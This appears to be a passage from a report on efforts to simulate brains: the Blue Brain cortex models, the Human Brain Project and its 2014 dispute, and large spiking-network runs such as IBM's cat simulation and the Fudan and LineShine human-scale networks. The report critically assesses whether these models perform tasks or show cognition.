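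The abstract states that the circuit did this "without parameter tuning", which is true only at the level of the network. The group had already fitted the ion channels and synapses to recordings from single cells and pairs. They also chose the calcium level, and ran all the comparisons close to the transition between the two states. They used 1.25 millimolar for the three-cell sequences. The sequences vanished at 1.0 millimolar, which is within the range of 0.9 to 1.1 that Markram and colleagues give for the living brain. The network therefore passed a weaker test than "without parameter tuning" suggests.

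### A larger piece of cortex

The project's next cortex model, first released in 2023, is about 140 times larger. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) describe its structure in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe its electrical behaviour in *Part II*. The model has 4.2 million neurons in eight subregions of the rat's touch cortex and 13.2 billion synapses, of which 4.1 billion connect cells over longer distances. As before, software inferred the connections from anatomy. Some of the data came from mice, adult rats or the neighbouring whisker area.

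The first simulations produced no activity. A piece of cortex receives much of its input from the rest of the brain, which the model left out. The group estimated that missing synapses outnumbered those in the full model by about two to one, and those in a smaller part of it, seven columns wide, by seven to one. They replaced the missing input with random electrical noise at the cell body, and wrote an algorithm that adjusted the noise until each population of cells fired at a chosen fraction of the rate recorded in living animals. They used a fraction because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and so overstate the average rate.

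This left ten free parameters, nine for the strength of the noise in different populations and one for its variability. That is very few for a model of this size, because once the group had fitted a synapse to recordings from pairs of cells, they did not adjust it again to improve the behaviour of the network. The average firing rates of the populations are an input to the model, so they can't count as evidence for it. The responses to stimuli are better evidence. Isbister and colleagues tested 72 combinations of settings with a simulated whisker flick, and 21 gave responses with roughly the timing and decay seen in animals.

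Isbister and colleagues also repeated three more complicated experiments in the model. In one, researchers had used light to silence excitatory cells in layer 4, a middle layer of the cortex, and found that cells in the layers above responded more weakly. The model reproduced this. Isbister and colleagues then cut only the direct connections from layer 4 to those cells, which no laboratory could do, and got almost the same result. This suggests that layer 4 acts on the upper layers directly, rather than through inhibitory cells in between. The model matched another experiment only partly, because one class of inhibitory cells responded reliably to visual contrast in the animals but not in the model.

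The full model was less stable than the seven-column part. With the settings that the group considered closest to the living brain, in which cells fired at 30% of recorded rates, the full model produced bursts across the whole network. It stayed stable at 25%. Isbister and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that real tissue of this kind cannot sustain higher rates. The noise may instead have been too strong, because they calibrated it on the smaller part and the full model has 45% more synapses per neuron.

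The synapses in these simulations had fixed long-term strengths, so the network could not learn. The project developed a rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on how much calcium enters the receiving cell. In 2022, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*, a single set of parameters for this rule matched experiments on several types of excitatory cell. András Ecker and colleagues (2024) then added the rule to a part of the model with 211,712 neurons, the same part that *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* had used to study groups of cells that fire together. After repeated stimuli, only a small share of the synapses had changed, the firing rates stayed stable, and the network responded more reliably and more specifically to each stimulus.

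### Whether the biological detail mattered

Detailed simulations take a lot of computing time. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*, from a different group, describes a model of just over 10,000 detailed neurons. Simulating one second of activity took about 96 core-hours, meaning 96 hours of work for one processor core, and building the model and running the experiments took 8 million core-hours. The researchers still had to search through combinations of poorly known parameters for ones that gave plausible firing.

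Simple neurons can produce much of the same activity. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann (2014) modelled a similar column of cortex with about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 300 million synapses. All the neurons had identical parameters, so the layers differed only in the number of cells and how they were connected. The neurons still fired irregularly and asynchronously, at rates that differed between layers and cell types much as they do in awake animals. The connection statistics were apparently enough to explain these patterns, without dendrites or dozens of cell shapes.

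Christian Rössert and colleagues (2016), working with Blue Brain, made a more direct comparison by converting the 2015 circuit itself. They moved every synapse to the cell body, filtered its signal to imitate the effect of the dendrite, and fitted a point neuron to each detailed one. The simplified circuit agreed well with the original on most of their tests. But this method requires building the detailed model first, and because they fitted the point neurons around one particular state of the network, the simplified circuit might behave differently from the original under other conditions.

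The Allen Institute's model of the mouse primary visual cortex (Yazan Billeh and colleagues, 2020) provides the cleanest comparison of multi-compartment and point neurons. It has about 230,000 neurons and exists in two versions with identical connections, one with multi-compartment neurons at its core and one made entirely of point neurons. The two versions responded to images with similar distributions of firing rates. However, the group had tuned both to recordings, and tuning can hide differences between models. Isbister and colleagues point out that this tuning adjusted the connections within the circuit to reach the recorded firing rates, which the Blue Brain rule forbids.

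Detail matters for some questions about biology. The EEG, the electrical signal that doctors record from the scalp, arises mostly from currents flowing along dendrites, which point neurons lack. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* therefore used about 210,000 neurons of the Blue Brain model to investigate where in the cortex such a signal comes from. The model is also well suited to studying a drug that blocks one type of ion channel. An AI developer would more likely want to borrow the patterns of which neurons fire and when, and the comparisons found little in these patterns that point neurons with suitable connections could not reproduce. The comparisons tested only simple stimuli, though, and the result could differ for a task that depends on what happens within a dendrite.

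### Whether the tissue does anything

Nobody has given the Blue Brain cortex a task to perform, so it has no score to compare with chance or with a rat's performance. It has no body and no output, and it lacks the neurons that would normally receive its signals. The closest thing to a performance test is an experiment in which Markram and colleagues stimulated two spots in the circuit and tested whether single cells responded differently to them. Many cells did when the spots were 150 micrometres apart, and the responses differed more in the timing of the first spike than in the number of spikes. The model's synapses release transmitter at random, so *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* investigated how reliable such responses are. The project reports that cells acting together can respond reliably even to weak input. The activity therefore contains information about the input, but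 the researchers extracted it and the circuit did not use it.

The evidence suggests that the overall statistics of the wiring matter more than the particular connections. All 42 versions of the small circuit, each with different connections, showed the same shift between synchronous and asynchronous activity. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* compared two versions with similar average connections between cell types, only one of which had the fine structure that comes from variation in cell shape, and found fairly subtle differences in firing. Isbister and colleagues made a larger change by rebuilding the inhibitory connections to follow rules that other researchers had found in an electron-microscope map of mouse cortex. They had to recalibrate the noise to restore the original firing rates, and afterwards the upper layers responded more strongly to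 a whisker flick and every layer responded later.

Neither experiment includes a rewired control, because the modellers replaced one plausible set of connections with another. The circuit also has no ability that shuffling its connections could remove.

The model does better on novelty and damage, at the level of tissue. Silencing its layer 4 cells had the same effect as in a living animal, although its builders had not fitted it to that experiment. The learning rule makes the network's responses more distinct without any outside algorithm adjusting the weights. But a change in responses is useful to an animal only if it helps the animal do something. Measured against the working definition of cognition, the Blue Brain cortex has realistic dynamics and perhaps one ingredient of learning.

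The project lends some support to Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that builders can copy low-level facts without understanding the whole. The group learned from the simulation that calcium would switch their circuit between states. However, the copy was an average assembled from many animals, and it needed artificial input calibrated to known activity before it behaved like living cortex. The project shows that this approach can produce realistic activity, but leaves open whether it can produce a mind.

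### The ten-year forecast and the closure

In July 2009, at a TED conference in Oxford, Markram said that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that his team could do it in ten years. When the project closed fifteen years later, at the end of 2024, its large cortex model had about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. The project's *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* claims a digital copy of the whole mouse brain, but only an "initial draft of a part" of the human brain. The forecast was wrong by a wide margin, even allowing for the Human Brain Project, which grew partly out of Blue Brain and took up the goal of building a human brain in 2013.

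The project's leaders nevertheless declared success. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines the mission as overcoming "most of the major obstacles" to building model mouse brains semi-automatically, along with parts of rat and human brains. By that definition, the project achieved a good deal. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024), from the Swiss university that hosted the project, lists nearly 300 publications, more than 5,000 reconstructed neuron shapes and over 100,000 electrical recordings, all of which other scientists can use. But *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* also describes the models as "not exact digital twins of a specific brain" and notes that lesser-known areas of the mouse brain have only simplified models.

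The claim about the whole mouse brain deserves the most caution. In its list of milestones, the Blue Brain Project cites three papers as validating the biological fidelity of its simulated tissue. Two are about the rat's touch cortex, and the third is about one region of the rat hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. None tests a whole mouse brain. The project says its mission was complete because it had developed a set of algorithms, which includes software for simulating a whole mouse brain, but being able to run a model doesn't show that it behaves like a real mouse brain.

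Critics had objected to the approach long before the closure. Moritz Helmstaedter, a neuroscientist who maps connectomes, told *Science* magazine in 2015 that the rat circuit contained no real findings and that combining a lot of data is not new science. This seems too harsh, given the calcium prediction and the later work on layer 4, though two decades of work produced few such results. Christof Koch and Michael Buice, of the Allen Institute, were more favourable. In a commentary alongside the 2015 paper, they called it the most complete simulation of a piece of brain tissue to date, and proposed an imitation game in which experimenters would try to tell the simulated tissue from the real thing. The journal *eLife* rated the findings of Isbister and colleagues "valuable", its term for work that matters within a subfield, and the evidence "solid".

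The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation that began work in 2025, took over the project's software and models. It runs virtual laboratories where researchers can explore brain data, build their own models and run simulated experiments on them. The Blue Brain Project describes the foundation's purpose as helping scientists study the brain and its diseases, a much more modest aim than building a human brain.

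## A ten-year programme and what it delivered: the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a European programme that provided money and staff to pursue Markram's ambition. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023 without anyone simulating a whole human brain. Its scientists did produce detailed brain atlases, a shared computing platform, models that may help surgeons treat epilepsy, and robots with controllers modelled on parts of the brain.

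### What the project promised

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a graphene project as "flagships", ten-year programmes with a headline budget of €1 billion each. In its proposal, the Human Brain Project (2010) had argued that data alone, though valuable, could not show how the brain's parts interact to support behaviour and cognition, and that scientists would need supercomputer simulations for that.

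The project planned to combine existing measurements into models, starting with the mouse brain and working up to the human brain, and to compare the models with experiments. Any disagreement would point to missing data, which laboratories could then collect for the next version. Researchers would gain understanding of the brain by experimenting on the improving models. According to a one-page summary by the Human Brain Project, engineers would also translate the models into a new kind of computer hardware, researchers would use them to control virtual robots, and new mathematical tools would help find biological signatures of disease.

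The project's leaders described its goal differently in different places. In 2012 the consortium wanted to "lay the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT means information and communication technology), a phrase the project's final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, quotes approvingly. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) points out that the grant proposal went further and included the aim "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram went furthest, renewing his ten-year forecast, this time for a simulation of the human brain at the level of cells, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

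The €1 billion was to come from several funders. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explained in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that the Commission would provide about €430 million for the core team. Scientists across Europe would have to raise most of the rest from national and regional funders, and then persuade the project to accept them as partners. According to Scientific American, the final total was €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding, but the project's final report says it includes contributions from partners. Divided among 155 institutions, the total comes to about €4 million each over ten years.

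### The dispute of 2014

In the spring of 2014, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide, from the plans for the project's second phase. The 18 principal investigators of that part of the project resigned, including its director. On 7 July a group of neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which objected to an "overly narrow approach" and asked for a careful review of the project's science and management. They said they would otherwise not apply for partnering grants, which were to supply about half the budget. More than 150 scientists signed at first, and about 750 had done so by September. One of them, Zach Mainen, complained in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the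 project had no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works. The Commission replied on 18 July that it was confident the objections could be met, according to European Sources Online's *EC 'confident' in human brain project*.

Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, two neuroscientists who had initially backed the project, set out the scientific case against it in *Nature* that September. They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis, and that the project had too little of either. Nobody had a detailed map of the connections between neurons, within or across brain areas, and laboratories had no common format for data collected under different conditions. Most importantly, they wrote, nobody had formulated biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. They feared that the project was becoming an expensive exercise in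 database management.

Supporters pointed out that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project, which went on to succeed. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological obstacles. Their reply is strong because researchers can finish reading a genome, but the Human Brain Project had no agreed test for when a simulated brain was complete. Richard Frackowiak, one of its co-directors, preferred to call it "a CERN for the brain", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Frégnac and Laurent replied that physicists at CERN share large instruments to test carefully constructed hypotheses.

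The planned cycle of simulation and experiment partly addressed the lack of data, since the model was supposed to show which measurements were missing. But the cycle needed experimenters, and the committee had just reduced their role. Markram blamed a dispute over funding and said that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite behind a single vision.

The project's board of directors began a mediation in September 2014, with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. In their 2015 report, the mediators advised the project to set fewer, concrete objectives that it could reach in the time available. They recommended using complementary models at several scales instead of a single approach, bringing back cognitive neuroscience, and awarding part of the budget through open competitions. They also told the consortium to describe its mission faithfully to the public. In February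 2015, the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body.

### What replaced the simulated brain

After the mediation, the project's scientists stopped trying to build a single model of the human brain up from its cells. They developed separate models for separate questions and worked on ways to connect them. For whole brains they mostly used population models, which represent each region with a few equations for the average activity of its neurons. These need far less computing power than a model of every cell, but they leave out the individual neurons and synapses that Markram had wanted to copy. The project's main tool of this kind is The Virtual Brain.

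*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, in the EU's research database CORDIS, lists the objectives for the last phase. They included a permanent digital platform called EBRAINS, an atlas of the human brain, greater capacity for researchers to model brain networks at several scales, and data and models of brain states and cognitive functions.

Cognitive neuroscience returned to the project with a smaller share of the funding. In 2016 the project restructured this work and held an open competition, which led to four main topics. Pipa and colleagues think the narrower focus helped. They found no major breakthroughs in the early cognitive work, which had produced datasets and many papers but made little use of the project's infrastructure. They also couldn't see how some studies from near the end of the project, such as one on cognitive decline in kidney disease, served its goals.

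### Atlases, software, epilepsy models and machines

To make the human atlas, researchers cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, and combined the images in three dimensions. The atlas maps more than 200 areas, and because it draws on several brains, it can show how an area's position varies between people. Its most detailed part, BigBrain, shows a single brain at nearly cellular resolution. The project also made a rat atlas with 224 regions and a macaque atlas with 88 areas. None of these is a connectome, and the human sections are far too thick for tracing synapses.

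EBRAINS gives researchers access to the atlases, datasets, simulation software and supercomputers. The Human Brain Project counted 1,029 datasets, 250 models and 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions on the platform by September 2023. Pipa and colleagues suspect the user figures are somewhat high because they may include people who logged in only once. In March 2023, the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep the platform running, but it later granted that amount for work until 2026.

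The epilepsy models are for patients whose seizures do not respond to drugs. Surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by removing the tissue where they begin, if they can find it. To build a model, researchers use the patient's brain scans to estimate how strongly the regions connect, and give each region equations that can produce seizure-like activity. They then use Bayesian inference, a statistical method, to adjust the free parameters until the model agrees with recordings of the patient's seizures from electrodes inside the brain. The fitted parameters indicate which regions start the seizures. The French trial EPINOV, which began in 2019 and recruited 356 patients, is testing whether the models make surgery more successful. Its results were not yet available when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024.

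The project also supported two neuromorphic machines, computers whose hardware imitates networks of neurons. Both are older than the project. SpiNNaker, which engineers developed with British funding, connects many ordinary digital processors that exchange short messages representing spikes. It runs in real time with steps of one millisecond, which suits robots. BrainScaleS uses analogue circuits and runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so it could reproduce a day of a network's activity in about nine seconds. The Human Brain Project paid for much of the software that let outside researchers use the machines, and it supported a second generation of both. SpiNNaker was the first of several systems in the project to run a model of a small cortical circuit at the speed of a living brain.

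A network running on either machine gets its cognitive abilities from its design or training, as it would on any other computer. One method researchers have used on the machines is e-prop, which adapts gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, to spiking neurons.

### The models that performed tasks

The project presented its final results as six "showcases", several of which involved no cognitive task. One was the epilepsy model. Another altered the connections between the two halves of a simulated brain to represent ageing and study why some people's abilities decline faster than others'. A third compared waking with anaesthesia, and examined how the synchrony of brain activity differs between mice, monkeys and humans. These models simulate conditions that affect thinking, but Pipa and colleagues write that the Virtual Brain models "currently lack the capacity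 to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition".

The fourth showcase simulated object and scene recognition, and included WhiskEye, a whiskered robot that combines sight and touch. The networks are based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. Although the designers supplied this theory, the networks learned to represent objects by reducing their prediction errors on the data.

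In the fifth showcase, a simulated robotic hand learned to turn and move objects. Its designers used reinforcement learning to train neural networks whose layout was loosely based on the brain. The same showcase included a model of two brain areas, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Its task was to alternate between places, which required memory of where it had just been. It learned one map of the physical space and another of the task, then combined them. Its designers based it on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error.

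The sixth dealt with movement. It combined models of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and of reflex circuits in the spinal cord. Some synapses in the model cerebellum changed as it ran, so it could learn from its own movements. In related work, researchers used an artificial cerebellum to control a robot arm. These networks followed anatomy in their general arrangement and gained their skill through practice, but their designers chose the learning rule and the task.

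These models do better than Blue Brain's cortex on the performance test because they perform tasks. It is harder to judge how well they perform them, because Pipa and colleagues name the tasks but give no scores to compare with chance or with an animal. The wiring test has little to check. The models' layouts borrow from anatomy at the level of brain areas and types of connection, but nobody copied them from a connectome, so there is no neuron-by-neuron wiring to shuffle. A more useful control would be an ordinary network of the same size with the same training. If it learned the tasks equally well, the brain-like layout would have contributed little.

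The memory model has the best claim to pass the novelty test, because it learned its maps and combined them, and its next move depended on stored information. This fits the working definition of cognition, though only for one kind of task. The cerebellum model also learned while running, but it learned something closer to motor skill than to thought. Pipa and colleagues report no damage test for either model. The epilepsy models come closest to one, because doctors can check whether removing part of a patient's brain stops the seizures as the model predicted. Even if every prediction were correct, the results would be evidence about seizures, not cognition.

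As examples of the hybrid path, the task models show that designers can turn ideas from neuroscience into working systems. Theory and training account for most of what the models do, so they are not evidence that copying the brain's structure produces cognition.

### Why the official verdict was positive

Pipa and colleagues, five experts appointed by the Commission, credited the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields. It produced more than 3,000 publications and 12 start-ups, and exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls the panel's conclusion "strongly positive", though EBRAINS is one of the main achievements the panel praised. The panel's independence was also limited, because its members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project and the leaders they interviewed included Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director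 from 2016. The panel did report serious weaknesses. It found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with few of its results on EBRAINS or tested in realistic conditions, and thought the robotics had only partly connected with the project's brain models.

The panel described the project's objective as building an infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data. The project largely achieved this, and the 2012 promise of "technical foundations" supports that reading of the objective. But it failed to emulate the brain's abilities or fulfil Markram's ten-year claim. A favourable judgement is easier to reach because the project adopted more achievable aims after the mediation. That was the right decision in 2015, but it makes the panel's assessment a poor guide to whether the original plan was sound.

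Some of the project's members were less satisfied. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Frégnac in Scientific American. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected ten years of work to yield a conceptual breakthrough and saw none. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, was more sympathetic. He thinks gathering data without a specific hypothesis is defensible when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

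### Funding a simulation before the data exist

The original plan depended on data that nobody could collect in time. No laboratory could map the connections of a whole human brain in 2013, and none can now. A simulation can reveal that a measurement is missing, but more computing power would not have filled the gap, because most of the model's parameters would still have been guesses.

In the epilepsy work, by contrast, doctors could scan each patient and record the seizures, so the modellers had the data they needed for a specific question, and a surgical trial could test their answer. The researchers also matched the level of detail to the data, modelling whole regions when they could not measure individual cells. This is the strongest argument for funding simulations in stages, paying for a larger or more detailed model only once the necessary measurements exist and a smaller model has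 passed a test.

Funders may find this advice hard to follow, because bold goals attract money. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Some of the tools it built early may also prove useful when better data arrive. Missing data did not cause all of its troubles, since the leadership was unpopular and the work was spread across many unrelated topics. A better-run project might have produced more science with the same money, but it would still have had no human connectome to simulate.

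## Simulating as many neurons as a whole brain has

Several groups, without waiting for a connectome, have built networks with as many neurons as a mouse cortex, a cat cortex or a whole human brain, drawing the connections at random or from coarse brain scans. The largest recent run, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and used most of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

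### Why memory and messages set the limit

Nearly all of these networks use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons or something equally simple, because a processor can update one with a handful of operations. Synapses are the bigger problem, because each neuron has hundreds or thousands of them and the program needs the target, strength and delay of each. At ten bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would take up a million gigabytes. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes (the individual computers that make up the machine) to fit their human-sized network. Together, those nodes have about 2.7 million gigabytes of memory.

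Spreading the network over thousands of nodes creates a second problem. A neuron's targets may be on thousands of different processors, and every spike must be sent to each of them. In the LineShine run the average message was only 357 bytes long, while the cables between nodes work efficiently with messages of several thousand bytes. Sending the messages one at a time would use only about 4% of the cables' capacity, so the program bundles spikes that are heading the same way. Spikes in this model also take an average of 76 time steps to travel along an axon, so the program can send them between nodes in the background while the processors do other work.

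Arithmetic accounts for a small part of the computing resources the simulation needs. LineShine sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second during the run, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory and the links between processors, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains.

A simulation can save memory by not storing its synapses. If a program draws a neuron's connections with a random number generator, it can keep only the generator's starting number, or seed, and draw the identical connections again each time the neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22% of the original by combining this method with a more compact index. Regenerating connections makes it possible to fit the largest networks in memory, but it works only if the connections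 are random and never change. It therefore rules out learning and the use of measured connectomes, both of which would make the networks more like brains.

Modellers report speed as the ratio of computing time to simulated time:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{computer}}}{T_{\text{brain}}}$$

At a ratio of 1, the simulation runs as fast as a living brain. At 65, one simulated day takes more than two months, which rules out studying slow learning even in a network that could learn. The ratio also depends on how active the network is, since every spike requires computation, so it is only a rough way to compare runs.

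### The main runs

Eugene Izhikevich, then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, completed the first run on the scale of a human brain in 2005. He used only 27 processors and regenerated the connections at every time step, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. IBM's 2009 run used 147,456 processors and was reportedly about 100 times slower than real time, but that figure comes from Love Meow (2009), a website for cat lovers that was passing on press reports, so it deserves little weight. Susanne Kunkel and colleagues developed software for the K computer in Japan that stores synapses more compactly. RIKEN, which housed the machine, reported in 2013 that simulating one second of activity in a network of over a billion neurons took 40 minutes.

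*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes a model from Fudan University in Shanghai that ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second.

A Japanese and American team took the opposite approach with the mouse cortex, simulating far fewer neurons but in more detail. Each neuron in the model, which ran on the supercomputer Fugaku, has hundreds of compartments, according to GeekWire (2025).

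| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than a brain | Source of wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | nearly 1,000 trillion | about 4.3 million | Random, following average anatomy |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | about 100 (press figure) | Random, following average anatomy |
| K computer, 2014 | over 1 billion | about 10 trillion | about 2,400 | Random |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | MRI scans of one person |
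| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, multi-compartment | 26 billion | 32 | Databases of mouse cell types and connections |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not stated | MRI scans |

Feng and colleagues report that the main part of their run took about 48 minutes, but they don't say how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so readers can't calculate how much slower than real time it ran.

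JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, is missing from the table because its record is so far a projection. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimated that a machine of its kind could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in the human cortex. For such estimates, they measured the memory that four processes on a single node used to build their share of a huge network, as though thousands of other processes were building the rest. No neurons fired in these trials, and the largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. Futurism's *Computer Brain* nevertheless reported that the team had demonstrated a network of cortical size on JUPITER.

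The same software ran a more structured model of 32 areas of macaque cortex that deal with vision. The model had 4.1 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time. Its wiring follows the anatomy of those areas, whereas any neuron in the Leonardo network could connect to any other. Golosio and colleagues use the Leonardo network as a benchmark for computers.

### The dispute over IBM's cat

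On 18 November 2009, at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, an IBM group under Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. The work was part of a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and won the Gordon Bell prize for achievements in high-performance computing. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) recounts that Henry Markram attacked the work in an open letter a few days later.

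Markram, then four years into the Blue Brain Project, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax and a "mass deception of the public". Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009) reports his view that the simulation did not even reach the level of an ant's brain. He objected mainly to the point neurons, which had no branches or detailed ion channels and so, he said, were missing "99.999% of the brain". The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) reprints this complaint alongside a remark Modha made before the announcement: "It's really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function."

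The IBM network did have as many neurons and synapses as the group claimed, and running it was a feat of engineering, which is what the prize rewards. The charge of a hoax is also hard to sustain, because Modha had conceded the main point in advance with his remark. But Markram was right that the number of neurons and synapses shows almost nothing about whether a network works like a cat's brain, and that comparing the network to a cat encourages people to think it does. The network did nothing comparable to an ant finding its way home.

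Markram's remedy was more biological detail. This part of his case has held up poorly, since his own detailed cortex never performed a task either, and point neurons reproduced most of its firing patterns. He had also made his ten-year forecast only four months before he accused Modha of misleading the public. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) described the central question as what it means to model a cat brain. For Modha it meant matching the number of parts, and for Markram it meant matching the kind of parts. Neither proposed testing what the model could do.

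### Fitting 86 billion neurons to a brain scan

The Fudan group went further than IBM by trying to make its model resemble a particular brain, that of the senior author, Jianfeng Feng. An MRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. Lu and colleagues gave each of about 24,000 voxels neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies. To connect the voxels they used diffusion MRI, which tracks water moving along bundles of axons and so shows roughly which parts of the brain are connected, but not which way the signals run. Less than 1% of the possible pairs of voxels had a link. Within those limits, the program chose individual connections at random. Neurons had at most about 1,000 synapses on average, while a real neuron can have 10,000.

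That left the strengths of the synapses. The group fitted them to functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen as a slow and indirect sign of neural activity, in this case every 0.8 seconds. Trillions of separate strengths would be impossible to infer from so little data. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that all neurons of one type in one voxel draw their strengths from a common distribution, and estimated only the numbers that describe each distribution, called hyperparameters. Let $\theta$ stand for the individual strengths, $h$ for the hyperparameters, and $L(\theta)$ for the probability that a network with strengths $\theta$ would produce the recorded scan. Then

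$$P(h \mid \text{scan}) \propto P(h) \int L(\theta)\, P(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta$$

A set of hyperparameters is probable if the networks it generates would tend to produce the scan that the group recorded. The program runs many copies of the network with slightly different settings, converts their firing into predicted blood-oxygen signals, and compares these with the next scan. It then shifts the settings towards those of the copies that matched best, and repeats this with the following scan.

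For a person at rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. But the program had kept adjusting the synapses to the same recording, so the figure measures how closely the model can follow a signal and is little evidence of whether it could predict one. The group also offset the two signals by two scans, because that gave the highest correlation.

The fit to scans is also no evidence that the size of the network matters. Lu and colleagues fitted a version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, then drew the synaptic strengths for larger networks from the same distributions. They present the highly consistent signals from larger networks of any size as a strength of the method, but this consistency also means that blood-oxygen signals can hardly distinguish a network of 86 billion neurons from one with a four-hundredth as many. Bossard, Bekri and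 Destexhe (2026) similarly argue in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that agreement with whole-brain signals does not identify one underlying cause. Lu and colleagues list the fit to scans as limited validation.

### Whether the Fudan model performed a task

The Fudan paper reports that a visual evaluation task was "successfully performed" with the model. In the task, one author lay in the scanner, looked at each of 30 pictures for three seconds, and rated how pleasant it was on a scale from 0 to 10.

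Lu and colleagues had no way to turn the pictures into input for the simulated neurons. Instead, they used the scan to estimate what current would make the model's primary visual cortex reproduce the activity in the person's own. They injected that current and let the activity spread through the rest of the network with its resting settings. The match in the visual region was 0.98, as expected after such a fit. Across the whole brain it averaged 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem. These three numbers are more informative than the 0.93, because the group did not fit the other regions to the task.

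The predicted ratings also came from outside the model. The group trained a separate statistical formula to relate the person's real brain activity to his ratings, then applied it to the simulated activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes an earlier version, reports 0.655 after dropping two badly fitted trials. It leaves the input regions out of the prediction so that the injected signal could not supply the answer directly.

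The visual cortex evidently contained some information about how much the viewer liked a picture, and the simulated network preserved it. But a person had seen and judged the pictures, and a formula fitted to that person's brain read out the result. In between, the simulated network passed the signal along. Lu and colleagues report that regions with more connections to the visual input matched the scans better, which suggests that the coarse wiring contributes something. However, they did not repeat the procedure on a network with shuffled links between voxels, which would have been a useful comparison.

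### What the four tests find

None of the runs in the table has a score on the performance test, because none of the networks had a task to perform. The mouse cortex model simulates a resting brain. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo said in its press release that the model "simulates both form and function", but Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that it has no very detailed sensory input, no plasticity and no neuromodulators, and that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". Feng and colleagues measure their success by how well the program scales, which does not depend on whether the neurons resemble those in a brain. The run kept 91% of its efficiency when they enlarged the network and the machine together.

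The wiring test hardly applies when a program chose the individual connections at random. Shuffling them would change little, because a new random seed already does much the same thing. Only the coarse map of links between regions comes from measurement, so shuffling that map would be a fair test.

The Fudan, mouse and LineShine models also cannot pass the novelty test, because their synapses do not change with experience. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they thought there was too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. The repeated adjustment in the Fudan model does change synapses, but an outside algorithm makes the changes using a recording of the right answer.

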